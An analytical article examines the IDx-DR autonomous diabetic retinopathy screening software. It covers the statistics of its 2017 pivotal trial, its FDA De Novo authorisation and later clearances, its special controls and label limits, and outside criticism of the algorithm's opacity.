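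The Wisconsin readers also noted signs of other eye diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 26 had drusen or a thinning of the layer beneath the retina, both signs of age-related macular degeneration. IDx-DR flagged 5 of the 11 and 13 of the 26. The latter share, 50%, is higher than the 29% it flagged overall. Drusen are yellowish deposits, so the software may sometimes mistake them for exudates, although some of these people may also have had mtmDR. Abràmoff and colleagues present these counts only as observations, and the numbers are too small to draw conclusions from.

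### Why sensitivity fell from 97% to 87%

An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 96.8% on the Messidor-2 photographs in 2016. The developers expected a lower figure in the trial, and the trial paper attributes the drop to three differences. The Wisconsin photographs showed depth and a wider area of the retina, so they could reveal disease that the software could not detect. Expert photographers took them, whereas clinic staff took the pictures that IDx-DR analysed. The trial also tested people as they came to primary care, while existing photograph collections may contain clearer pictures and more obvious disease.

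All three explanations are plausible, but the trial can't separate them. A human grader given only IDx-DR's four photographs would probably have missed some of the same 25 people, and comparing the two would show how many errors came from the photographs and how many from the software. The paper instead cites older studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of cases.

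### Differences between groups and between repeat tests

The researchers tested whether age, sex, race, ethnicity, HbA1c, clinic or clouding of the lens affected accuracy. None had a significant effect on sensitivity, and the only significant difference in specificity was that it was higher in people over 65 (p = 0.030). This difference may be real, since the retina's shiny surface in younger people can look like exudates. But testing seven factors against two measures makes 14 comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about half the time.

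The lack of other differences is weak evidence of equal accuracy. Even if the 198 people with mtmDR had split into two equal groups, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting a gap in sensitivity only if it was about 13 percentage points or more. Most of the actual groups were unequal in size, which made gaps even harder to detect.

In the repeatability study, 24 trial participants each went through the imaging process ten times. Every result was the same for 23 of them, and the other participant had nine negative results and one positive.

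The reported agreement of 99.6% (234 of 235 usable examinations) comes from examining each person ten times, so the examinations are not independent evidence. Results changed for one of the 24 people, and with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from near zero to about 21%. Inconsistent results are most likely for people whose scores are close to the software's threshold, and a group of 24 may include hardly any of them. High agreement also doesn't show that the software is accurate, because software that missed the disease in the same patient all ten times would have perfect agreement.

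### What counted as success?

Some experts were not convinced when the paper appeared in August 2018, as Muoio reported in *AI diagnostic tool plows through FDA clearance, but some experts not convinced*. The way the paper describes its targets is one reason for caution. It reports that the system "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints", which it gives as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Abràmoff said in Ocular Surgery News' *Artificial intelligence zeroes in on DR* (2018) that the results were superior to what the company had agreed with the FDA.

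To succeed, the trial had to rule out unsatisfactory performance, defined as a sensitivity below 75% or a specificity below 77.5%. These were the null hypotheses, and the trial had to reject both, each with no more than a 2.5% risk of doing so by mistake. The higher figures of 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, which the planners used to calculate how many people they needed. They aimed for 149 people with mtmDR and 682 without, to give at least an 85% chance of success if the software performed at those levels.

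IDx-DR passed this test comfortably. Its sensitivity interval starts at 81.8%, above the 75% threshold, and its specificity interval starts at 88.3%, above the 77.5% threshold. With this many participants, an observed sensitivity of about 82% and specificity of about 81% would also have passed, although both are below the "endpoints" that the paper lists.

Specificity exceeded its stated target of 82.5%, since the entire interval is above it. The point estimate for sensitivity, 87.2%, also exceeded its target of 85%, but the interval extends more than three points below that target, so the data are compatible with a true sensitivity of 82% or 83%. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would score at least as well as IDx-DR did in about one trial in five. The trial showed that sensitivity is higher than 75% and probably higher than 85%.

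The paper and the FDA's summary also report a "retrospective power" of 93% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size, which is useful when planning the trial. Power calculated afterwards from the observed result adds no information to the confidence interval.

The target for imageability is less clear. The University of Iowa's *FDA's first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018) includes it among the superiority endpoints that the system exceeded, but the trial paper's table of endpoints has thresholds only for sensitivity and specificity. The FDA's summary gives a related target from IDx's plan for testing the system with new operators, which required usable photographs from at least 80% of people. The trial achieved 96.1%.

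### How common was the disease?

Abràmoff and colleagues report that 23.8% of participants had mtmDR, although 198 of 819 is 24.2%. They describe the sample as representative of Americans with diabetes in age, sex, race and ethnicity. But recruiters sought out some participants for their high blood sugar, which raised the prevalence. Of these 319 people, 101 (31.7%) had mtmDR, compared with 97 (19.4%) of the 500 recruited normally.

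The second figure, a prevalence of 19.4%, is the better guide to an ordinary clinic. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 194 have mtmDR. At a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, IDx-DR would correctly flag about 169 of them and wrongly flag about 75 of the other 806. The PPV would be about 69%, down from 72.7%, and the NPV would rise to about 97%.

Even the 19.4% figure may not apply elsewhere. Clinics invited patients in sequence to volunteer, rather than drawing a random sample, according to Syfrah (2016), a website that republishes the trial's registry entry. People who already had regular eye examinations, or who already knew they had DR, would have been less likely or unable to join. Ten practices also can't represent the whole country, and the average HbA1c among people from ordinary recruitment was 8.1%, which suggests that many had poorly controlled diabetes.

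### The 73 people without a complete result

All the documents report 819 people in the main analysis, but their accounts of the other 73 differ. The FDA's 2018 summary gives two conflicting sets of numbers, one early on and another later.

| Document | People with a reference grading | Of these, no result from IDx-DR | Of these, had mtmDR | No usable reference grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial paper, 2018 | 852 | 33 | 10 | 40 |
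| FDA summary, 2018 (later passage) | 857 | 38 | 10 | 35 |
| FDA summary, 2022 | 850 | 31 | 5 | 42 |

The differences barely affect imageability, which ranges from 95.6% to 96.4%. The number of people with mtmDR who got no result matters more, because counting them as missed cases would lower sensitivity to 85.2% using the 2022 counts and 83.2% using the 2018 counts. None of the documents explains why the counts changed. Reclassifying a few borderline images could explain the change, but that is a guess.

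The paper describes the trial as "intent-to-screen", a design that normally counts everyone who starts the test. But the main analysis includes only people with valid results from both examinations. When the researchers assumed the worst case for people without a reference grading, sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%.

The two 2018 documents describe this calculation differently. According to the paper, the researchers assumed that all 40 ungraded people had the opposite diagnosis to IDx-DR's result. In the FDA's summary, the assumption is that all 35 had mtmDR. That assumption could not have changed specificity, because it adds nobody to the group without the disease.

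The paper's version doesn't clearly match the reported figures either. Lowering sensitivity to 80.7% requires counting about 16 ungraded people as missed cases. Counting the other 24 as false alarms would give a specificity of 556 of 645, or 86.2%, well below the reported 89.8%. The adjustment for enrichment might explain part of the gap, as might ungraded people who also had no IDx-DR result.

The paper's conclusion that even the worst case would rule out the null hypotheses has a further problem. The paper reports an interval of 76.7% to 84.2% for the sensitivity of 80.7%, which is narrower than a sample of this size would normally produce. A standard calculation for 173 of 214 people gives about 75% to 86%. The lower end is almost exactly the 75% that the trial had to exclude, so the result would be borderline.

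This worst case is very unlikely, because the software would have to be wrong about every person whose reference images the readers could not grade. The main finding holds under any realistic assumption about these people, but the worst case does not leave the comfortable margin that the paper reports.

### Who paid for the trial and who analysed it?

IDx raised $22 million to complete the trial, according to Ocular Surgery News. Like Abràmoff, his co-author and University of Iowa colleague James Folk had a direct financial interest in the result. Folk owned shares in IDx and sat on its board. Abràmoff and Folk designed the study with Philip Lavin, a statistician and paid consultant to IDx. Lavin also devised the analysis plan, oversaw the locking of the database and analysed the data.

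The other two authors, Michele Birch and Nilay Shah, declared no competing interests. Shah worked for Emmes, the firm that managed the trial. All five authors signed confidentiality agreements with IDx.

Company funding is normal for a device trial, since the FDA expects the manufacturer to supply the evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* discloses that Digital Diagnostics also paid for the 2023 trial of a successor system with a handheld camera. The important question is how much the company could influence the result.

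IDx had little room to influence the results of the 2017 trial once recruitment began. It registered the study in November 2016, about two months before the first participant enrolled, and fixed the software and its threshold in advance. The Wisconsin readers graded the images without seeing the software's results, and there was no interim analysis that could have prompted a change of plan. Anyone can recalculate the main accuracy figures from the published counts.

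The company had more influence over the design and the presentation. With input from the FDA, it chose the levels of performance the trial had to rule out, and its authors decided to put 85% and 82.5% in the abstract. These choices make the result look more decisive, but they don't change how many people the software diagnosed correctly.

Outside researchers would need the individual records to settle the remaining questions, such as sensitivity among the 97 people with mtmDR from ordinary recruitment. According to the paper, the data are available "upon reasonable request" from Abràmoff or Lavin, but according to the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces, the sponsor will not share individual participants' data.

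## Why did the FDA allow a diagnosis that no clinician checks?

The FDA decided that IDx-DR would probably do more good than harm, mainly because it could find disease in people who were not seeing an eye doctor. The agency accepted that the software would miss some cases and relied on later tests and eye examinations to catch them. It also set conditions that replace part of what a clinician would do, including a clinical trial, training for camera operators and a narrow label.

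### The De Novo route

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The federal rules for eye devices (eCFR, *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*) put eye charts in class I and ophthalmic cameras in class II. Class I devices need only the general controls, such as truthful labelling, that apply to all devices. Class II devices usually must also meet special controls written for their type. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding kind of review. A new type of device with no equivalent on the market starts in class III by default, even if its risks are modest.

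A De Novo request asks the FDA to place a new type of device in class I or II. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* page, the agency intends to grant the request if the controls give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective and its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. If the FDA declines, the company can't legally sell the device and has to seek premarket approval or return with better data. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a regulation for that type of device, and later devices of the same type can take the shorter 510(k) route.

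IDx filed its request on 12 January 2018 and the FDA granted it on 11 April, 89 days later. The agency's current goal for these decisions is 150 review days. The review was faster partly because the FDA had designated IDx-DR a Breakthrough Device, as the University of Iowa (2018) reported that February. The designation is for devices that offer more effective diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions and meet one of four further criteria, such as having no approved alternative.

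Companies with a breakthrough designation get priority in the review queue and can agree the design of a clinical study with the FDA in advance. Their devices still have to meet the FDA's standards for safety and effectiveness, according to its *Breakthrough Devices Program* page. Abràmoff said the designation confirmed what IDx had "believed for a long time", but it reflects a device's promise and is weak evidence that it works. By the end of 2025 the FDA had made 1,246 designations, and only 185 marketing authorisations had followed.

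### The benefit-risk argument

The FDA explained its reasoning in the decision summary for IDx-DR (file number DEN180001), which Innolitics reproduces. Testing in primary care could reach more people, and earlier detection could lead to treatment that saves their sight. Photographing an eye carries almost no physical risk, so the main danger is a missed case that delays treatment. The FDA considered this risk low because the software is accurate. DR also progresses slowly, so repeat tests give further chances to find it. Patients should still see an eye professional about other conditions, and some of those visits will reveal DR that the software missed. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes are supposed to have every year.

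The summary accurately refers to "potential" increased access. The trial tested each volunteer once, so it couldn't show whether clinics would reach people who skip eye examinations. *FDA Permits Marketing of AI-based Device to Detect Certain Diabetes-related Eye Problems* (2018), the agency's press release as reprinted by Drug Discovery and Development, includes a comment from Malvina Eydelman, who ran the FDA division responsible for eye devices, that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. The 2023 federal survey put the share at about a third.

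Even with the lower figure, a rough calculation shows why an imperfect test could be worthwhile. In the earlier example, 194 of 1,000 people with diabetes have mtmDR. If 66% have eye examinations that miss nothing, doctors find about 128 of the 194. IDx-DR would find about 169 if all 1,000 took the test.

The comparison is less favourable if the software mostly tests people who would have seen an eye doctor anyway. If everyone who now has an eye examination switched to IDx-DR, the software would also have to test about three in ten of the people who now go without one to find as many cases as before, assuming that disease is equally common in both groups. The FDA's summary contains no data on how many unexamined people a clinic would reach.

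In the trial, the risk of a missed case was about one in 23 for people with a negative result, but one in eight for people who had mtmDR. The FDA's position that the risk is low is better supported by the fact that every missed case was at the mildest level that counts as mtmDR, but the FDA didn't use this in its discussion of risks. That discussion also leaves out the possibility that someone might skip an eye examination because of a negative result.

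Diabetic retinopathy usually progresses slowly, which leaves time for a later test to catch a case that the first one missed. Repeating the test on an unchanged eye may not help much, since 23 of 24 people in the repeatability study got the same result all ten times. If the software's errors are that consistent, a person with a false negative would probably get another one the next day. A test a year later has a better chance because the disease may have reached a level that the software reliably detects.

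This works for most patients, but DR can progress very rapidly in pregnancy, and the FDA said that clinics should not use IDx-DR on pregnant patients.

The FDA's argument is weakest where it relies on yearly retesting to catch cases that IDx-DR misses. IDx-DR is valuable because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and the decision summary has no evidence on how many of these people would return each year.

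A test during a routine diabetes appointment takes less effort than a separate trip to an eye doctor, so someone who skips the trip might still take the test. But people also change doctors, lose their insurance or stop attending appointments. Of the 1,000 people in the example above, about 25 would have mtmDR that IDx-DR missed. If a random half of patients returned each year, about six of those 25 would still have had no second test after two years, and about three after three years. The same people probably skip appointments repeatedly, which would make long gaps between tests more common.

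The instructions on retesting are also inconsistent. The software's result screen gives an interval of 12 months, but according to the warnings in the summary, physicians should strongly encourage another test "at an appropriate point in the future". Neither makes the clinic or the company responsible for reminding the patient.

The FDA expected eye professionals to catch "some percentage" of missed cases at annual examinations. But the press release from the day of the decision said only that patients need a complete eye examination at 40, at 60, and whenever they have symptoms such as blurred vision. Someone who followed that advice could go almost twenty years between examinations. Patients who see an eye doctor every year get little from IDx-DR, and those who never see one lack this safeguard, so the safeguard mainly helps people who go every few years.

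The FDA's reasoning about false alarms is sound for the individual patient. An eye doctor examines the patient before any treatment, so a false alarm shouldn't lead to unnecessary laser treatment or injections. But it does take up an appointment. In the example of 1,000 people, about 75 of the 244 whom IDx-DR flagged would not have mtmDR, and under the label, physicians are to refer every flagged patient immediately. Where eye specialists are scarce, seeing those 75 could delay care for people who need it. The FDA mentioned "alarm fatigue" as a possible effect but did not estimate its size. According to the summary, the request also included no information on patients' views.

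### Why not require an expert to check the photographs?

The purpose of IDx-DR was to make testing possible without someone trained to read retinal images. Having a clinician check every result would probably catch some of the software's mistakes, but it would require a trained reader for every patient. The FDA said in its press release that health care providers who don't normally work in eye care could use the device because it doesn't need a clinician to interpret the results. The trial also tested the software without a clinician's check, so its accuracy figures are for the software alone.

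Another option is to have human graders read the photographs remotely, as England's national screening programme does. The FDA did not have to decide whether this would work better, because a De Novo decision depends on whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks.

The FDA also described the device more cautiously than IDx did. IDx advertised an "autonomous" diagnostic system, while the FDA called the output a "screening decision" in its press release. The regulation requires the label to warn that the device provides "a screening diagnosis only" and that follow-up care is critical. The FDA was therefore allowing a test to determine who needs an eye doctor, while leaving the full diagnosis and treatment decisions to that doctor.

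### The special controls

The FDA put IDx-DR in class II and created a new type of device, the "retinal diagnostic software device", under 21 CFR 886.1100. A company must meet six special controls to sell such a device. The table shows what IDx supplied for each one.

| Control | What the manufacturer must provide | What IDx supplied in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Software documentation | A hazard analysis, a full description of the algorithms, minimum camera specifications, a cybersecurity process, and measures for handling failures | All of these, for software in the FDA's "major" category of concern |
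| Clinical data | Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV with confidence intervals, under expected conditions of use, plus variation between users and cameras | The trial in ten primary care practices and the 24-person repeatability study |
| Training | A programme that teaches operators to take good photographs | One four-hour session |
| Human factors testing | Evidence of how the training affects users' performance | Three phases of tests and improvements, then the trial itself |
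| Change protocol | A definition of changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Rules for deciding when a new version needs a 510(k) |
| Labelling | Instructions, warnings and a summary of the clinical results | The warnings and limits described below |

Each control addresses a risk that the FDA identified. Clinical data, software checks and the change protocol are meant to limit wrong results. Training and human factors testing, which tests whether ordinary users can operate a device properly, are meant to prevent unusable photographs.

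Human factors testing helped IDx replace some professional skill with a camera procedure, on-screen feedback and teaching materials. The company trained people who had never photographed an eye and used the results to revise all three. The trial then tested the finished version with new operators.

The controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The thresholds in the FDA's summary, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, applied to IDx's own trial. A later company only has to measure its device's accuracy and persuade the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent. The controls also don't require separate results by age or race.

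They also don't require a study after the device goes on sale. Manufacturers must report adverse events under the general rules, but a missed case of DR is hard to recognise as an adverse event. Nobody rereads the photographs, and the disease may not be discovered for years. By then, the patient and the eye doctor may have no reason to connect it to the earlier test.

The FDA added the controls to the federal code on 21 January 2022, almost four years after the decision, through its order *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022). The controls still applied in August 2026. The FDA's files describe IDx-DR as software that the company updates in numbered versions, although the regulation describes this type of device as having an "adaptive algorithm", which might suggest that it learns from each patient.

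### How the label limits the software

IDx-DR is autonomous only within a narrow range of uses. The limits in the 2018 label, the decision summary and the press release are:

- **One disease.** The label warns patients not to rely on the software to find anything other than DR and DME, and it specifically mentions glaucoma.
- **One camera.** Clinics may use only images from the Topcon NW400.
- **Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of DR.** The trial enrolled nobody under 22, and IDx did not ask the FDA to extend its findings to children.
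- **No symptoms or relevant eye history.** Clinics should not use it on people with blurred vision, floaters or lasting vision loss. The same applies to people who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, or who have certain other retinal conditions, such as a blocked retinal vein.
- **Prescription only.** Federal law allows sale only to physicians or on their order.

Most of these limits match the people and equipment in the trial, so the label mostly keeps IDx-DR to uses for which there is evidence. The clinic has to apply the limits, however, because the software receives only photographs and can't check whether the patient is pregnant, has floaters or already has a diagnosis.

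The label also says that physicians should review IDx-DR's results and advise patients about referral, but a primary care doctor with no training in reading retinal photographs can't tell whether the software is right. The doctor can still explain the result, make the referral, and notice when a patient with a negative result has symptoms that call for an eye examination.

### Later clearances relied on the first decision

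After a De Novo grant, the company can get a new version cleared through the 510(k) route by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a version already on the market, known as the predicate. Digital Diagnostics used this route twice.

The FDA granted the first clearance, K203629, on 10 June 2021. According to Innolitics, most of the changes were to the program on the clinic's computer. On-screen guidance for taking the photographs replaced a printed guide, and the program gained a training mode and feedback on image quality during the examination. Clinics could hide the result on the screen, but it still appeared in the final report. The company supplied usability tests but no new clinical data, arguing that the changes did not affect clinical performance.

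The FDA issued the second clearance, K213037, on 17 June 2022 for version 2.3, which had a new image quality classifier. Because the classifier could affect who gets a result, the company ran the new software on the photographs from the 2017 trial. Innolitics reports that the reference gradings covered 850 people.

| Measure | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a result from the first photographs, without eye drops | 533 (62.7%) | 552 (64.9%) |
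| People with a result from the final photographs | 819 (96.4%) | 809 (95.2%) |
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 553 of 614 (90.1%) |
| Sensitivity if every "no result" counts as a miss | 173 of 203 (85.2%) | 171 of 203 (84.2%) |

The new version accepted more of the first photographs but ultimately gave a result to ten fewer people. The small rises in sensitivity and specificity are what you would expect if the diagnostic part stayed the same and those ten people dropped out of the count, so they don't show that the new version was better at finding disease.

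The test can't show how version 2.3 would perform with new patients. In 2017, operators retook photographs until version 2.0 accepted them or no attempts remained, so the final photographs suited the older version. In a clinic, operators would retake photographs that version 2.3 rejected, and some of those ten people might then get a result. A new trial could have shown this, but the FDA did not require one.

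The FDA cleared version 2.3 by comparing it with the 2021 version, whose clearance relied on the 2018 decision. The clinical evidence for all three comes from the same 2017 trial. This is reasonable for small changes, but any weakness in the trial, such as the small number of people with severe disease, carries over to each later version.

The 2018 decision opened the same route to competitors. In late August 2026, Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* listed eight FDA decisions for this type of device. Three were for IDx-DR, two for Eyenuk's EyeArt, two for AEye Health's AEYE-DS, and one for iHealthscreen's iPredict-DR, which the FDA cleared on 2 July 2026. The list shows no IDx-DR clearance after June 2022, but the software may have changed since then, because the company can make some changes without a new submission.

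### When does a new version need FDA review?

Under IDx's 2018 protocol for software changes, the company must get a new 510(k) clearance before selling a version with changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for instance by altering the rate of missed cases or false alarms. It can release smaller changes without one. The FDA's summary does not give the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how large a change in accuracy would trigger a review.

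The FDA now offers a different arrangement, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In the plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their possible effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission for each one. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's current guidance for AI, which is not binding, is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

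| | IDx's 2018 protocol | Predetermined change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To identify changes that need a new submission | To get approval in advance for specific changes |
| Significant change | New 510(k) before sale | No new submission if the plan covers the change and the company follows it |
| Small change | Company can release it | Company can release it under the ordinary rules |
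| Change that the company did not foresee | New 510(k) if significant | New submission if significant |

If Digital Diagnostics wanted to retrain its lesion detectors to miss fewer cases at level 35, a large enough improvement would require a new 510(k) under the 2018 protocol. With a PCCP, the company could have specified the retraining method, the test photographs and the required accuracy, then released the new version once it passed.

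All three IDx-DR decisions came before the 2022 law, so none of them includes such a plan. To add one, Digital Diagnostics would have to make a new submission. A research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues covering 2023 to 2025 found that most makers of AI devices were not using the plans either, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*.

The rules are still developing. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The FDA had also made finalising guidance on plans for medical devices in general a priority for 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *AI as health care*). AI is again among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI,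 surgical robots next year*).

These plans let companies release updates faster. The FDA took about nine months to clear version 2.3, submitted in September 2021, although the main change was to the image quality check. But the plans also mean that the FDA no longer reviews each significant update before it reaches patients. With assistive AI, a clinician who sees the images might notice that a new version has started to make mistakes. IDx-DR is used without such a clinician, so the company would have to catch the mistakes through the tests it commits to in its plan.

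## What is not public about the algorithm, and does it matter?

Outsiders can't inspect IDx-DR's source code, and they don't know the score at which it reports disease or whose photographs its developers trained it on. The FDA has seen much more than anyone else outside the company. The secrecy does little to weaken the accuracy figures, because the pivotal trial counted the software's mistakes, and checking that count doesn't require the code. It matters more for questions that the trial was too small or too narrow to settle, such as how well the software works in groups with few participants.

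### What the FDA, researchers and the public can see

One of the special controls requires the company to give the FDA a "full characterization" of the software's technical parameters, including its algorithms. IDx did so, according to the 2018 summary on Innolitics. Its file also contained design specifications, a revision history and a list of "unresolved anomalies", known faults that the developers have not fixed. The public summary gives only the titles of these documents, so outsiders can't tell how many faults there were or how serious.

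Researchers can read the published papers, the patents, and the trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan, which are on the journal's website. The papers describe the general method, in which separate detectors find lesions and a second model combines their outputs. Judging by their titles, only two of the seven patents that Abràmoff and colleagues list concern finding lesions or choosing the features that tell one pattern from another. Three cover imaging equipment, and the other two cover the optic nerve and the blood vessels. Researchers can also ask for the trial data, although the registry entry rules out sharing individual records.

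The public can read the papers and the FDA's summaries. According to the trial paper, IDx holds the copyright to the source code, and the code is "not available". Copyright doesn't explain this, since open-source software is also copyrighted, and the company has chosen to keep the code private.

Publishing IDx-DR's code alone would reveal fairly little, because a neural network's behaviour depends on its trained filters. To study the software properly, an outsider would need those filters or permission to run it on photographs they choose.

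The missing information about the training data is more important. The developers used more than a million lesion patches, but one badly damaged retina can supply many patches, so the total doesn't show how many people they came from. The trial paper doesn't break those people down by age, race or country, name the cameras, or explain who marked the lesions and how they settled disagreements. A detector learns from its examples, including any mistakes in them, so if the experts often overlooked faint microaneurysms, the detector would probably overlook them too. None of the FDA's three summaries describes the training data.

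### Has anyone published the decision threshold?

The trial paper calls the threshold "pre-set" but doesn't give its value, and neither do the FDA's summaries. The value would mean little by itself, because the software's score has an arbitrary scale.

The trial's results at other thresholds would be more useful, because they would show how many of the 25 missed cases a slightly lower threshold would have caught and how many more people it would have wrongly flagged. Abràmoff and colleagues report accuracy at only one threshold, so a health system with plenty of eye specialists can't tell whether a lower one would suit it better. The clinic also doesn't see the score, so a patient who falls just short of the threshold gets the same result as one with a healthy retina.

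### Why does the regulation say "adaptive algorithm"?

The federal rule defines this type of device as software with an "adaptive algorithm", but IDx-DR does not learn from the patients it tests. In *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*, a commentary on the trial, Keane and Topol (2018) describe the belief that diagnostic AI keeps learning during use as a common misconception. Developers train such a system on labelled images, then stop the training and set the thresholds. After that, it behaves much like diagnostic software without AI.

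The FDA's summary does not define "adaptive". The agency may have meant that the algorithm adapted to examples during development, or that the company would improve it over time. Both readings fit the special controls, which require a protocol for deciding when a change needs review, a requirement that would make little sense if the software altered itself after every patient.

The word is still misleading, because lawyers and engineers often use it for software that keeps changing after it reaches the market. According to Sundholm (2025), a law article on "adaptive and opaque" medical AI, the potential of such systems is largely untapped because the FDA's approach is too rigid. IDx-DR had been on sale for almost seven years by then, so it can't be adaptive in that sense.

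### What did the critics object to?

The radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner discussed IDx-DR in a July 2018 blog post on the safety of medical AI. According to a summary by the blogger treszkai (2018), the post mainly argues that risk rises in steps, from software that processes images, to software that decides which patients doctors see first, to software that makes diagnoses itself. IDx-DR had reached the third step, and Oakden-Rayner thought regulators in several countries seemed too relaxed about it. The post raised the possibility of a disaster on the scale of thalidomide, but accepted that many people with diabetes go without eye tests and that a wrong referral decision rarely threatens sight immediately.

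According to the summary, Oakden-Rayner was also concerned that the FDA had approved the system "without clinical testing". Taken literally, this is wrong, because 900 people had taken part in a trial. The criticism is fair if it means that nobody had tested whether the system helped patients keep more of their sight.

Keane and Topol made that version of the objection directly. Their example was computer-aided detection for mammograms, which the FDA approved in 1998. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. A large study later concluded that it did not make diagnosis more accurate and might cause doctors to miss cancers. Keane and Topol called the IDx-DR trial an important milestone but wanted studies in which the software's results affect care, with randomised trials where feasible.

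They also pointed out a practical weakness in the label, which excludes people already diagnosed with DR. Patients with DR often miss appointments and may not know what treatment they have had, so a clinic that relies on their memory will sometimes test people it shouldn't.

*No Doctor Required* (Bjarnason, 2023) quotes a later post in which Oakden-Rayner objected to calling an autonomous device a "normal detector", because the name suggests it handles only low-risk findings. The same concern applies to IDx-DR's negative results. Most people who take the test get a negative result, and a few of those people have mtmDR.

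The 2018 critics wanted more evidence about patients. The case against secrecy comes mostly from writers on medical AI in general, who are concerned with whether outsiders can predict failures, check for bias and notice when the software changes, more than with the secret code itself.

### Can outsiders predict where it will fail?

Software can fail when the people or equipment in a clinic differ from those in its training data. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, treat this mismatch as one of the main short-term risks of machine learning in medicine. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), on work by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, gives the example of an algorithm that had learned features of the hospital where it was developed instead of patients' symptoms. Testing it in the same hospital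 might not have exposed the fault.

This objection largely does not apply to cameras in the United States, because the label allows only the camera used in the trial. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, found that the FDA's approvals for eye-imaging AI specify the camera, whereas European and Australian ones do not. Several of the products they reviewed were more accurate with some cameras than with others.

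The trial gives less information about how the software performs in different populations. It took place in ten ordinary clinics, so it shows that the software works outside a laboratory, but it included only 12 Asian participants, which tells a clinic in a mostly Asian neighbourhood almost nothing. That clinic would have some reassurance if the company disclosed that thousands of Asian patients had contributed training photographs, and a good reason to run its own check first if very few had.

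A good average can also hide failures on some types of case. In an article on The Health Care Blog, Oakden-Rayner and Jared Dunnmon imagine a cancer detector that does well overall but struggles with a rare, aggressive type that makes up 5% of cases. If it caught 90% of the other cases and none of the rare type, its overall sensitivity would still be 85.5%.

The trial gives some reassurance about this, because IDx-DR flagged all 16 people whom the trial paper describes as having proliferative DR. However, with so few people, that result is also compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 79%. Keane and Topol similarly concluded that the trial could not show how well the system finds the most severe disease. Even if the code were published, more people with severe disease would have to be tested to find out.

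### Can outsiders check for bias?

Companies disclosed the racial make-up of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020, according to The Regulatory Review. The FDA's summary for IDx-DR gives the race and ethnicity of the participants in the trial that tested it, but IDx disclosed nothing similar about its training data.

An auditor could look for bias without the source code by running a known version of the software on photographs from a varied group of people with reliable diagnoses, then comparing error rates between groups. The obstacle is getting access to the software. Ong and colleagues describe three independent comparisons of such products in which several manufacturers either didn't reply or withdrew, citing commercial reasons or giving no reason. They don't name those manufacturers, so this is evidence about the industry and not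 specifically about IDx.

According to Innolitics, the program on the clinic's computer has been able to store photographs locally since the 2021 update. A clinic could therefore ask an expert to read a sample of them and compare the expert's readings with IDx-DR's results. Measuring sensitivity well would take hundreds of patients, but a smaller check could still reveal a serious problem.

### Can outsiders notice a new version?

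The FDA's summaries give version numbers for the three parts of the system at each decision.

| Part | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis software, which checks quality and makes the diagnosis | 2.0.1 | 2.1.1 | 2.3.0 |
| Program on the clinic's computer | 2.0.1 | 3.2.0 | 3.5.0 |
| Web service that connects them | 1.0.0 | 1.1.2 | 1.2.0 |

The public record between these decisions is thin. The 2022 summary describes an update to the clinic program from version 3.3.0, although the FDA had cleared version 3.2.0 the year before. The company probably released 3.3.0 as a small change, which the rules allow without review, but a later filing is a poor way for the public to find out. The same summary lists 3.2.0 elsewhere, so 3.3.0 could also be a clerical error.

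Since 2022 the screen in the clinic has displayed the version of the analysis software, according to the version 2.3 summary on Innolitics. Staff can now see that the software has changed, but they can't tell from the version number whether it has become more or less accurate. Matching the version to published research is also difficult. Ong and colleagues reviewed 131 studies and found that only 35 (27%) reported which version they had tested.

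The trial can't resolve this objection, because it tested one locked version in 2017. The later test of version 2.3 on the trial's photographs helps, but a public log of changes with accuracy figures for each would be better.

### The case for keeping it private

The developers answer complaints about opacity by saying that IDx-DR looks for the same lesions as a doctor. The FDA's summary similarly says that the software analyses "specific disease features that are important to a retina specialist". But only the company's engineers can use the detectors' findings to trace mistakes, so IDx-DR is about as opaque to outsiders as a whole-image network.

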